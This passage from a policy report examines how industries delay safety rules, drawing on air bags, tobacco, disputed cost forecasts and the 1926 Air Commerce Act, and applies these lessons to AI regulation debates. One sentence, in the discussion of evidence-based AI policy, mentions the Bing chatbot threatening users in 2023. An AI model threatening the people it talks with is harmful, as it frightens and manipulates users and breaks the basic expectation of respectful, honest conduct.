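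These are good reasons not to draft a law from a poll, but weaker reasons to ignore what people want the law to achieve. Airline passengers don't need to understand jet engines to want someone competent to inspect them. If ignorance drove the demand for AI rules, support should fall as people learn more, but Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI supported regulation more. This is weak evidence against the sceptics, because the test of knowledge had only three questions, one of which had the company Anthropic as its answer. Polls have also found majorities for AI rules in both parties under very different wordings, which suggests the answers aren't random.

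If voters' views on AI carry no information, a legislator has to judge a safety bill on its merits. The low priority voters give AI is then no more a reason to reject the bill than their high support is a reason to pass it.

The political scientist V. O. Key gave legislators a more self-interested reason to pay attention. In *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), he argued that politicians have to consider "latent" opinion, the views people would hold if something made them care. After a serious AI accident, voters who had ranked AI below crime and taxes would want to know what their representatives had done about it, and few would accept that the issue had polled at 7% as an excuse for inaction.

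## How industries resist safety standards

A company can gain a lot from opposing a safety rule even if it eventually loses. Suppose a rule would cost a firm $100 million a year, and a $5 million lawsuit delays the rule by two years. The firm saves $195 million even if it loses the case. American car makers and their allies delayed the air bag for much longer. Federal officials first proposed requiring it in 1969, and it became mandatory in every new car in 1997.

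### Seven ways to delay a rule

Firms tend to use these methods in roughly the order below because the later ones become useful only once a government starts writing a rule.

| Method | What firms argue | How it causes delay |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute the harm | Nobody has shown that the product is dangerous | Officials must prove the danger before they can discuss a remedy |
| Blame the user | Careless people cause the injuries | Governments try education and policing first |
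| Offer voluntary measures | The industry is already fixing the problem | Legislators wait to see whether the measures work |
| Demand more evidence | A rule would be premature | Each study takes years and raises new questions |
| Challenge the rule in court | The agency exceeded its powers or made a mistake | The agency must defend the rule or write it again |
| Weaken the rule during drafting | The aim is good, but firms need flexibility | A weak rule passes, and legislators treat the matter as settled |
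| Seek a friendlier level of government | One national rule is better than fifty state ones | A weak national law overrides stricter local ones |

Firms often use several methods at once. They may also fight minor rules to keep an agency busy. Mashaw and Harfst cite a car safety campaigner's account of an unnamed industry executive, who said that if companies tied regulators up in little things, "they never get to the big ones". The remark is second-hand, but it is consistent with the regulator's early record in court. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and its predecessor lost six of the ten lawsuits over their rules that courts decided between 1968 and 1978.

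Each of these methods can be legitimate, because some products are safe, many users are careless, and courts are supposed to stop agencies from imposing bad rules.

### Air bags, from the first proposal to the rescission

An air bag inflates within a fraction of a second when sensors detect a crash. It is a passive restraint, meaning it protects people without requiring them to do anything. That was its main attraction in 1969, when few Americans wore seat belts.

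Car makers could hardly deny that crashes killed people, so they argued about drivers and about air bags. In 1970 Ford asked the government to accept a seat belt ignition interlock instead of air bags, a device that would infuriate buyers of 1974 models. Abeles (2004), in *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, lists the industry's other objections. Air bags might fail to inflate, go off by accident or injure someone in a moderate crash, and any of these could lead to lawsuits. Companies also said that air bags would cost too much. This was among their most successful arguments, although their cost forecasts tended to be too high.

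In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, Ford's two top executives, complained to President Richard Nixon at the White House about safety rules. The government later postponed the passive restraint requirement by two years, to August 1975, and let companies install interlocks in the meantime.

Car makers also sued. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the agency's power to require technology that companies had not yet fully developed. But it threw out the crash test for air bags because the agency had described the test dummy too loosely. The objection was reasonable, since two laboratories could have got different results from the same car. The ruling left in place the option of using interlocks, Ford's alternative to air bags. Interlocks made the public angry with the regulator, and in 1974 Congress banned the agency from requiring them and gave itself a veto over future passive restraint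 rules.

According to Mashaw and Harfst, the agency also had trouble in court because judges wanted real-world evidence that a new safety device was practical. Companies could challenge a rule before anyone had to install the device, so there was often no such evidence. General Motors did sell about 10,000 cars with air bags in the mid-1970s, but then stopped.

In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman decided not to require passive restraints and instead arranged a voluntary trial in which companies would sell up to 500,000 cars equipped with them. His successor, Brock Adams, cancelled the trial in 1977 and ordered passive restraints in all new cars by the 1984 model year.

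Adams's rule allowed either air bags or automatic seat belts, which moved into place when the door closed. Officials expected companies to put air bags in about 60% of cars, but the companies planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and most of these would be easy to detach. In October 1981, under President Ronald Reagan, NHTSA rescinded the entire rule, including the air bag option, because too many people might detach the belts the companies had chosen.

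### State Farm, the 1984 rule and the mandate

Insurers had a financial reason to oppose the carmakers because they pay for injuries. State Farm and other insurers sued, and in June 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in their favour. In a passage that Abeles quotes, the Court wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost". All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring air bags alone. Five of them also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly.

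The Court told the agency to reconsider and give proper reasons, but did not order anyone to install air bags. In July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule that covered 10% of each company's cars in the 1987 model year and all of them by 1990. She made two large concessions. Companies could still use automatic belts, and she would cancel the whole requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws by April 1989.

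Car makers promptly spent tens of millions of dollars lobbying state legislatures to make people wear seat belts. The campaign put the responsibility on drivers and was partly meant to stop the federal rule, which could end if enough states passed laws that met Dole's conditions. Too few did, so the rule survived. But belt use rose from about 14% in 1984 to roughly half by 1990, and the campaign probably saved many lives by promoting belt laws.

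Many companies first complied by installing automatic belts, which customers disliked. The belts could also be dangerous, because people sometimes forgot to fasten the separate lap belt. In 1991 the head of NHTSA conceded that the government should have required both air bags and ordinary belts.

By then the industry's resistance was collapsing because customers had begun to want air bags. Chrysler and Ford led the change, and the three big Detroit companies went from selling about 400,000 cars with air bags in 1989 to nearly two million in 1990. In December 1991 Congress required air bags for the driver and front passenger in every new car by September 1997 and every new light truck a year later. Abeles considers the spread of air bags almost inevitable by that point, so the mandate mattered less than it would have in the mid-1970s, when hardly any cars had them.

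### Where the car makers had a point

NHTSA estimates that air bags had saved 12,776 lives by August 2003 and about 50,000 by 2017. In 1977 it had predicted that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but air bags have saved fewer than 3,000 a year even with nearly every car equipped, largely because most people now wear belts. Belts save several times as many people as air bags, so the car makers were right that getting drivers to buckle up would save the most lives.

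Automakers were also right that air bags could kill. The federal crash test required a car to protect an unbelted man of average size when it hit a barrier at 30 miles per hour, so the bag had to inflate with great force. That force could break the neck of a child or of a small driver sitting close to the steering wheel. NHTSA attributed about 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008 to air bags. Most of the victims were passengers, and over 90% of those passengers were children and infants, many of them unbelted or in rear-facing infant seats.

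Car makers had warned since the early 1970s that airbags could endanger children. In 1997 the government changed its test to allow gentler airbags, and child deaths from airbags became much rarer. An earlier airbag mandate would probably have saved more people overall, but it might also have killed more children, since fewer of them rode in safety seats in the 1970s.

When an industry resists every rule, its good objections are harder to recognise. These companies had objected to nearly everything, so it was easy to mistake their warnings about a real danger for another excuse. Regulators could have used the warnings to write a better test.

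### How the tobacco industry manufactured doubt

Cigarette companies kept denying that smoking was harmful long after their own staff had accepted it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use this history in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* to warn about what happens when only companies know the risks. By 1954, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the American Cancer Society had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. That year, the companies published statements stressing how uncertain the science was and promised to fund more research.

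Tobacco companies' internal documents differed from their public statements. In 1953 a chemist at R. J. Reynolds reviewed the published research for the company and found that it supported a link between smoking and cancer. In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote that nicotine was addictive and the company was therefore selling an addictive drug. A 1969 memo from the same company stated, "Doubt is our product", and explained that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind.

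Companies can create doubt without faking any results. Suppose a product is harmful and each honest study has a 60% chance of detecting the harm. Of 20 studies, about 12 will find it and eight will not. A company that publicises only those eight can make the question look open. It can also pay for sound research on another cause of the same harm. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) notes that tobacco companies promoted work on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. The research was correct, but it drew attention away from cigarettes.

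When denying the harms of smoking stopped working, tobacco companies tried to influence the wording of warnings and turned to Congress, which was friendlier to them than the states. The U.S. Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Legislators in South Dakota had proposed putting a skull and crossbones on cigarette packs, but the companies lobbied for a single line of text instead. Congress required one from 1966, which told smokers only that cigarettes "may be hazardous". The same law barred states from requiring a stronger warning on the pack.

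Lawsuits eventually made many of the tobacco companies' internal documents public. In 1998 the four largest companies signed a settlement with states and territories, estimated to cost them $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

### Is "evidence-based" AI policy a delaying tactic?

Seventeen academics published a statement on how governments should approach AI in September 2024, five days before California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that a "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risk it addresses, because a law might otherwise do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that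 AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines.

Newsom said in his message vetoing SB 1047 that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Transformer, a publication about AI policy, observed that the sudden calls for evidence implied that the bill had no evidence behind it.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, compared such calls with the tactics of tobacco and oil companies. They accept that people make these calls for different reasons. Their argument runs as follows:

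1. The available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to publish, some harms are hard to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.
2. Governments that insist on strong evidence will therefore neglect some risks systematically.
3. Some rules produce evidence. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while *process* rules govern how they work, for instance by making them register models, assess risks and report incidents.
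4. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now.

Casper and colleagues list 15 such process measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one. They also criticise the 2024 statement for omitting the business ties of five of its 17 authors, who included a Meta vice president and several company founders. The statement later gained a note that some of its authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name any.

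Policymakers should have been told about those ties, but the ties don't make the statement wrong. The statement also calls for much of what Casper and colleagues want, including more transparency, incident reporting and early-warning tests. It proposes that people who disagree about the risks agree in advance on how to respond if particular evidence appears, which is close to the "if-then" rules that Winter and Bullock recommend.

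The statement's main weakness is that it doesn't define "highly committal" or specify how much evidence would be enough. SB 1047 combined process rules, such as safety plans and audits, with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Opponents could therefore use the statement against the whole bill, including the parts that would have produced evidence.

The case against demanding evidence before regulating also has weaknesses. Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess whether certain quotations come from critics of AI rules or from earlier opponents of action on tobacco and climate change. The quotations do sound alike, but an honest request for evidence sounds much like a dishonest one. Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to think that demanding scientific proof was "always a formula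 for inaction and delay". American drug law is a counterexample. It requires proof that a drug is safe and effective before sale, and this protects patients because the seller has to provide the proof.

Newsom commissioned *The California Report* after his veto, and two of the people who wrote the 2024 statement had leading roles in it. In the report, published in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues define evidence broadly to include simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. They recommend public disclosure, independent testing, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

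They use tobacco and oil companies as examples but say they are not attributing the same motives to AI companies, many of which have published safety policies and supported transparency. They add that it is too early to know whether the companies will keep these commitments.

By mid-2025, the two camps largely agreed on what to do first and disagreed mainly about when to restrict AI itself. That September, Newsom signed a law based largely on disclosure. The demand for evidence may have helped delay the law by a year and keep some of SB 1047's stronger provisions out of it, but it did not lead to decades of inaction, as it had with tobacco.

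### What researchers have measured

Before a U.S. agency issues a rule, it usually has to let the public comment. An industry could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that only its own experts can check. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information.

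Among comments of the same length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did. Many commenters cited their own work, but businesses were not clearly more likely to do so than others. Just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, made 55% of the self-citations.

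Tran and colleagues suggest that businesses' calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, since businesses cite so little evidence themselves. Citation counts can't establish this, because a company may be describing its own operations, for which there is nothing to cite, and the "business" category was not limited to AI developers. The researchers also could not tell whether the comments influenced officials. The study covers only one possible route of influence, and companies can also use lobbying, hearings and the press.

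Another route is through research itself. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 article is mostly about social media, and it is an argument supported by examples rather than a measurement. They describe companies burying awkward findings, funding academics whose methods suit them, and restricting access to data. They also accuse Meta, Facebook's owner, of judging benefits and harms by different standards:

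- In one study of well-being, its researchers counted a benefit as statistically significant if p was below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that large less than 10% of the time.
- In a study of the 2020 election, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. After a correction for testing many effects at once, the figure equivalent to p was 0.076, and the researchers did not count the result as significant.

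The correction is good practice. The problem is that under the looser standard, the election result would have counted.

The same team, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, later examined 295 papers in leading journals for *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026). They found that 49% had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Fewer than half of those papers disclosed the ties. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties.

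Papers with industry ties were common in research on why users share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work. This is what one would expect if companies preferred users to take the blame, but it could also mean that researchers with other interests don't seek company money. A tie doesn't show that a finding is wrong, and any recent funding or collaboration counted as a tie, even if it had nothing to do with the paper.

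Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which a large majority of the computer science professors examined had at some point worked for, or received money from, big technology companies. Comparable figures for AI safety research would be more useful. In a field like this, an agency would struggle to find enough experts with no industry ties, so it needs to know what ties they have.

### How to tell resistance from sound criticism

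When judging a company's objection to a safety standard, it is more useful to ask what would answer the objection, and whether the company would then accept the standard, than to ask about the company's motive. Companies have a financial reason to make good objections as well as bad ones.

| Objection | What could have answered it | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| The air bag test used a poorly specified dummy | A better specification | Correct, and officials could fix it |
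| Air bags could kill children | Tests with child-sized dummies, and gentler bags | Correct, but car makers also used it to oppose the rule itself |
| Drivers would detach automatic belts | Air bags, or belts that were harder to detach | Plausible, but only because car makers had chosen that design |
| Nobody had proved that smoking caused cancer | Nothing the companies were willing to accept | False, as their own staff had recognised |

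Regulators can apply this test while the argument is still going on. They can ask a critic of an AI rule what result would justify it, who should do the testing and by what date, and whether the critic supports giving outsiders the access they need. A critic who wants better evidence should welcome these measures, so objecting to them too may be a sign of wanting delay. A critic can still have good reasons to oppose a particular disclosure rule, for example if it would reveal security weaknesses, but should then be able to suggest a safer version.

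An industry's objection is also more credible when groups with different interests share it. Insurers stood to gain from fewer injuries, and their support for air bags made the car makers' general case against the bags less convincing. If insurers or safety researchers had also warned that the bags were too forceful for children, regulators would have had good reason to change the test sooner.

The best evidence that a company opposes a safety standard in bad faith is a contradiction between its private and public statements, but outsiders rarely see it in time. Most of the tobacco industry's internal documents came out decades late, and a more careful company might never write such things down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an opposing lawyer could use an engineer's email about a possible design flaw in court. Unless the law requires companies to record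 the risks they find, a company that sincerely objects to a standard may leave the same records as one that objects in bad faith.

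## How accurate industry's cost warnings have been

The most common argument against a safety rule is that it will cost too much, and opponents usually give an estimate that can be checked later. Car makers' forecasts of the cost of air bags tended to be too high. Most of the other industry forecasts that researchers have checked were also too high, often by a factor of two or more. But some of the best-known comparisons are between two forecasts, rather than between a forecast and what companies spent. The most careful studies examine government forecasts, which are often wrong but show no clear bias in either direction.

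### What counts as an accurate forecast

To check a forecast, a researcher has to know how much firms spent because of the rule. Companies seldom publish this, and they would have done some of the spending anyway, so even the "actual" cost is partly an estimate.

The answer also depends on which cost the researcher checks. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, show this with an invented rule that limits each plant's pollution to 25 units a day. The government expects to find 100 plants, each emitting 100 units. The other columns are ways in which it could turn out to be wrong:

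| | Forecast | Equipment is cheaper | There are more plants | Plants were already cleaner | Several errors at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 100 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 200 |
| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Pollution cut, units a day | 7,500 | 7,500 | 11,250 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
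| Cost per unit cut | $2,667 | $1,333 | $2,667 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

In the last column, the forecast was too high per plant, too low per unit of pollution and exactly right in total. Critics and defenders of the government could each pick the figure that suited them.

### What the comparisons found

In their final results, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) counted a forecast as accurate if it came within about 25% of the later figure. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 of 28 rules and too low for three. People often quote the summary of the 1999 draft instead, which has the same title and gives 12 too high and six too low out of 25. The six appears to be a mistake, because the draft's own results show that forecasts of total cost were too low for two rules and forecasts of unit cost were too low for six.

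Unit costs showed no such pattern for the two main American agencies in the study, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In the draft, their unit-cost forecasts were too high for six rules, too low for six and accurate for seven. Total costs were lower than forecast largely because the rules cut less pollution than officials expected. When OSHA limited emissions from coke ovens in 1976, for example, steel companies spent far less than forecast, mainly because many of them did not fully comply. As a result, workers got less protection than the rule promised.

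*Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reports 34 newer comparisons of forecasts with outcomes, covering 24 rules. The forecasts showed a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. At least one cost forecast was far too low. The EPA required fuel companies to use more biofuel, and in 2013 the price of the credits they used to comply rose as much as 1,400% above the agency's cost forecast. The credit price is an upper limit on the rule's effect on fuel prices. The EPA had counted on advanced biofuels that were slow to arrive.

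Harrington and colleagues studied only regulators' forecasts, so their results can't show whether industry exaggerates. The evidence on industry's forecasts is thinner but points more consistently to overestimates. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reviews the main studies. In 1980 the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared forecasts of capital spending under five pollution rules. Industry's forecasts were too high for four of the rules, and the EPA's for three. In 1997 Hart Hodges looked at 12 rules and found that industry's forecast was too high every time, and more than double the later cost in 11 cases. Harrington and colleagues criticise related work by Goodstein and Hodges because some of its comparisons used a later forecast instead of an observed cost.

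### Why forecasts run high

Companies have a reason to give high cost estimates, but honest forecasters can also overestimate costs by missing the ways people will adapt. American officials expected a strict limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle to require destroying at least 17,000 animals. Farmers changed their practices after the limit took effect, and only three cows had to be destroyed. In 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, a coolant that doesn't destroy ozone. By the 1990s most new American cars used it in their air conditioners.

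Agencies also often propose a strict rule and soften it when companies object, but they don't always update the cost estimate. The original estimate then looks too high compared with the actual cost, because it was for a stricter rule.

Delay can similarly make a cost warning look dishonest. If an industry's alarming forecast wins it several extra years, engineers can use that time to find cheaper methods, and the final cost will be lower than the forecast. Harrington and colleagues think the cost would probably have been closer to the warning if the government had acted at once. A low cost after a long wait is therefore weak evidence that the rule would have been cheap at the start.

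### Where the famous numbers come from

Campaigners for regulation often point to catalytic converters, which remove pollutants from a car's exhaust. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Government Regulation* reports that industry expected them to cost $860 a car, while the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the U.S. government, put the figure at $288 in 1972. Pew cites a 2005 paper by David Gerard and Lester Lave. Both numbers are forecasts, so comparing them can't show which was right.

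The National Academy of Sciences (1973) also published a much less reassuring estimate, in a February 1973 letter to Congress. It put the cost of catalyst systems, including equipment, extra fuel and maintenance, at $225 to $270 per car per year for the first five years, compared with a 1970 engine. The five-year total is $1,125 to $1,350, more than industry's $860.

A month later, Chrysler ran a full-page advertisement warning that owning and driving a car could cost $1,300 more. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) reproduces the advertisement. Chrysler got the figure by multiplying $260 a year by five, and it credited the yearly figure to the scientists advising Congress. Its warning was close to the Academy's own estimate.

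Chen and colleagues cite estimates that emission controls actually cost $875 to $1,350 on a 1981 car, in 2002 dollars. Consumer prices rose about 4.3-fold between 1972 and 2002, so that is roughly $200 to $315 in 1972 dollars. The Academy's $288 falls within this range, and industry's $860 is about three to four times the estimated cost.

However, the cars of 1981 did not have to meet the standards companies had warned about. Congress had wanted nitrogen oxides cut to 0.4 grams per mile by 1976, but the government postponed the standards several times, and the limit for 1981 was 1.0 grams. About a third of the petrol cars from 1981 and 1982 also had waivers from the carbon monoxide limit. Industry's figure was probably still too high, but nobody can say by how much, because no company had to meet the original standards on the original schedule.

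Vinyl chloride, the raw material for PVC plastic, is a clearer example of a misleading comparison. After several workers died of a rare liver cancer, OSHA cut the permitted exposure in 1974 from 500 parts per million to 1. A study for the plastics industry's trade association warned of losses of $65 billion to $90 billion and about two million jobs, but that was the cost of shutting the industry down, which would have happened only if companies could not meet the standard at all. By later estimates, the industry spent less than $300 million. It is fairer to compare that spending with the government's forecast of about $1 billion, which was still more than three times too high. Within a year of the rule, a company had introduced a "stripping" process that reduced exposure and improved production.

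The acid rain law is probably the strongest example of industry overestimating a rule's cost. Pew reports that in 1990 a power company president cited a trade association study putting the cost of the proposed law at $5.5 billion a year, rising to $7.1 billion in 2000. In 2003 the White House budget office put the actual cost at $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion a year. Some of the saving was luck, because railway deregulation had made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal, which would have cut emissions by about two million tons even without the law. The law also let companies trade permits, so those that could cut pollution cheaply made more of the cuts. Harrington and colleagues found in a draft that regulators had overestimated the cost of seven of the eight rules that used permits or charges of this kind.

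### Simpson's warning about averages

Simpson shows that cost forecasts can be unbiased even when the average ratio of forecast to actual cost is above one. Suppose a rule will cost either $50 million or $150 million, with equal probability, and an honest official forecasts $100 million. The ratio is 100 ÷ 50 = 2 if the low cost occurs and 100 ÷ 150 = 0.67 if the high cost occurs. The average ratio is 1.33, although the forecast is right on average.

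Counting how many forecasts were too high can mislead in the same way. If four rules cost $50 million each and a fifth costs $300 million, the average is $100 million. An official who forecast $100 million for every rule would be too high four times out of five and still get the total right. Actual costs may well follow this pattern, because most rules turn out to be manageable and a few are very expensive.

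Simpson therefore ran a different test, fitting a line that related forecasts to later costs for 18 rules, eight of them Dutch. If forecasts are unbiased, the line should have a slope of 1 and pass through zero. His had a slope of 0.95 and passed close to zero, and chance could explain the differences. He acknowledges that 18 rules are far too few to prove the forecasts unbiased. The forecasts were inaccurate, ranging from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times as much.

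This is a good defence of regulators but a weak one of industry. In Simpson's own examples, about 59% of unbiased forecasts turn out too high. If that rate held generally, there would be only about a 0.2% chance (0.59^12) that all 12 forecasts in Hodges's study would be too high. Hodges may have picked striking cases, but he would have had to be very selective to get that result from unbiased forecasts.

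### Costs that nobody counts

Industry can fairly object that these studies leave out some of the largest costs. According to Harrington and colleagues, agencies' estimates routinely cover equipment and running costs but not managers' time, disrupted production or investments that companies decide not to make. In models of the whole American economy, the long-run cost of regulation has come out 30% to 50% higher than firms' spending on compliance, but nobody has been able to test these models properly.

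Early emission controls also made cars worse to drive. *Nonpecuniary costs of automobile emissions standards* estimates that, under the first standards of the 1970s, this harmed drivers more than the expense of the equipment and extra fuel did. Better technology later allowed cars to improve again. A comparison based on the price of a catalytic converter would leave out these changes in how well cars drove.

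Products that nobody develops are even harder to count. Peltzman tried to measure such a loss by estimating how many new drugs the 1962 law had prevented, and economists still argue about his estimate. Some gains also go uncounted, such as cleaner methods that a company would not have looked for without the rule.

Researchers also can't observe the cost of rules that governments never adopted. Some of those rules might have been ruinous, in which case the adopted rules make regulation look cheaper than it would have been if governments had adopted them all. Others might have been cheap but failed because legislators believed an inflated forecast.

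### What complying with AI laws might cost

Forecasts of what AI rules will cost already differ widely. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the supplier of a "high-risk" system worth about €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to comply with the proposed AI Act, and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have it checked. That July, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, forecast that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years, and would cost a small business using one high-risk system up to €400,000.

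Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that the €31 billion figure assumed the worst case, in which firms were not yet doing anything the Act required. Much of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality management system (documented procedures for designing and checking products), which CEPS put at €193,000 to €330,000 for a firm starting from nothing. A firm needs only one such system however many products it sells, so the cost per product falls as the firm grows. This is one reason people say such rules favour large companies.

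The number of systems covered is uncertain, as is the cost of each. The Commission assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation, examined 106 AI systems used in business and classed 18% as high-risk, with another 40% unclear. If all the unclear ones were high-risk, the total cost would be almost four times the cost at 15%, even if the Commission's estimate of the cost per system were right.

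In 2025 California's privacy agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions, and its staff lowered their estimate of the first-year cost from $834 million to $143 million. They expected the narrower rules to exempt about 90% of the businesses originally covered. Anyone who later compares actual spending with the $834 million will find a large overestimate, mostly because the rules changed after the forecast was made.

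Supporters of AI rules can also understate their cost. Winter and Bullock describe the abandoned federal reporting rule as an occasional email, which leaves out any work companies would need to do to produce the information, such as running tests. The extra cost is small if companies already run those tests, but otherwise the tests account for most of it.

Nobody has checked any of these forecasts against experience. In December 2026 the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply, and businesses had until January 2027 to comply with California's rules on automated decisions. Governments could make a later check much easier by asking a sample of firms now what they spend on testing, documentation and oversight. Once the rules apply, firms will have a reason to attribute all that spending to the law, and it will be too late to find out what they would have spent without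 it.

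## When companies ask for rules or restrain themselves

Companies sometimes ask for safety rules even when they expect the rules to cost them money. The American aviation industry did so in the 1920s, and several AI developers have done so since 2023. A firm may want a safer industry, a rule that hurts its competitors more than itself, or both. AI developers have also delayed or cancelled products that no law stopped them from releasing, so some people hope that governments can leave part of the regulating to the companies.

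### What a firm can gain from a rule

Government inspection can win back customers who no longer trust an industry's claims about its products. In the 1880s several European countries banned American pork because of fears about parasites. Congress set up federal inspection of exported meat, and Germany lifted its ban in 1891.

A law can also limit a company's liability. American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors while one accident could bankrupt them, so in 1957 Congress capped damages at $560 million per accident. One national rule may be cheaper to follow than many local ones, which is partly why American car makers accepted federal exhaust limits in the 1960s, after California had set its own.

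Companies may also want their rivals to bear a cost that they already bear themselves. The United States banned most spray cans containing chlorofluorocarbons in 1978. When further limits looked likely in 1986, American manufacturers came out in favour of an international agreement, because a purely American rule would not have applied to their foreign competitors.

### Why the aviation industry wanted the Air Commerce Act

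In the early 1920s almost anyone in the United States could buy a war-surplus aeroplane and sell rides in it. When one of these pilots crashed, careful operators lost customers too. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes an airline industry with sceptical customers, inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance, and no network of airports or marked routes. A federal licence would help customers and insurers tell careful operators from reckless ones.

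Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs thinks this was not quite accurate, since manufacturers distrusted each other and their lobbyists often couldn't agree. Hoover began pressing for a federal aviation bureau in 1922, according to Legal History Blog (2022), but getting a law took four years even with his support and the industry's. Defenders of states' rights objected to federal control, and many politicians were still angry about the industry's poor record in the First World War.

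President Calvin Coolidge broke the deadlock by appointing a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which heard 99 witnesses and reported in just over a month. Congress then compromised on how much regulation to leave to the states. Only aircraft and pilots in interstate or international commerce would need federal licences, but everyone using the federal airways would have to obey the same traffic rules.

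Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. The FAA, which regulates aviation today, describes what followed in *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, its profile of the first federal aviation regulator. From 1927, aircraft in interstate commerce needed a licence and an identification number, and their pilots and mechanics needed licences too. Anyone who failed to apply in time faced a $500 fine. The government also tested aircraft designs and investigated accidents.

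In return, the government built and ran the lights and radio beacons that pilots used to navigate, and by early 1929 it had lit an air route across the country. The Act was therefore partly a subsidy, which makes the industry's enthusiasm less surprising. It also made one department responsible for both promoting aviation and investigating accidents, some of which the department's own work might have helped cause.

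The industry's later dealings with government were less admirable. In 1930 MacCracken, by then a private lawyer, chaired meetings between the Postmaster General and the large airlines to decide who would carry the mail. Most of the contracts went to three companies, smaller operators complained, and in 1934 the government cancelled all the contracts. In 1938 Congress gave a new agency control over fares, routes and entry into the industry, as the law professor Sitaraman (2025) told a Senate committee. Officials could now turn away a safe airline because they thought there were enough airlines already, whereas the 1926 Act had let any pilot who met the standard have a licence.

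### Stigler's theory of who regulation serves

The 1938 airline system became evidence for the best-known theory of regulatory capture. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He accepted that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, plainly hurt the industry, but thought his theory could explain these exceptions too. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

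Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control who could enter it, and that regulators would often slow the growth of new firms. He explained that an industry might prefer limits on entry to cash because they keep the benefit for existing firms, while cash attracts newcomers who take a share. If ten firms split $100 million a year from the government, each gets $10 million, but if the money attracts ten more firms, each gets $5 million.

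Stigler noted that the airline regulator had not allowed a single new major carrier since 1938. Interstate trucking certificates drew more than 5,000 applications a year, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew enormously. Stigler also compared the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks, where roads were better, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

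The theory does not hold as a general law. According to an essay in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, two small case studies are far too little evidence for the phrase "as a rule." The essay also notes that the United States dismantled much of its control over airline and trucking competition in the 1970s and early 1980s, even though established firms supposedly benefited from it. In the same period, Congress passed many consumer and environmental laws that industry had not asked for. Car makers fought air bags for two decades, so the air bag rule was not one they had acquired for their own benefit.

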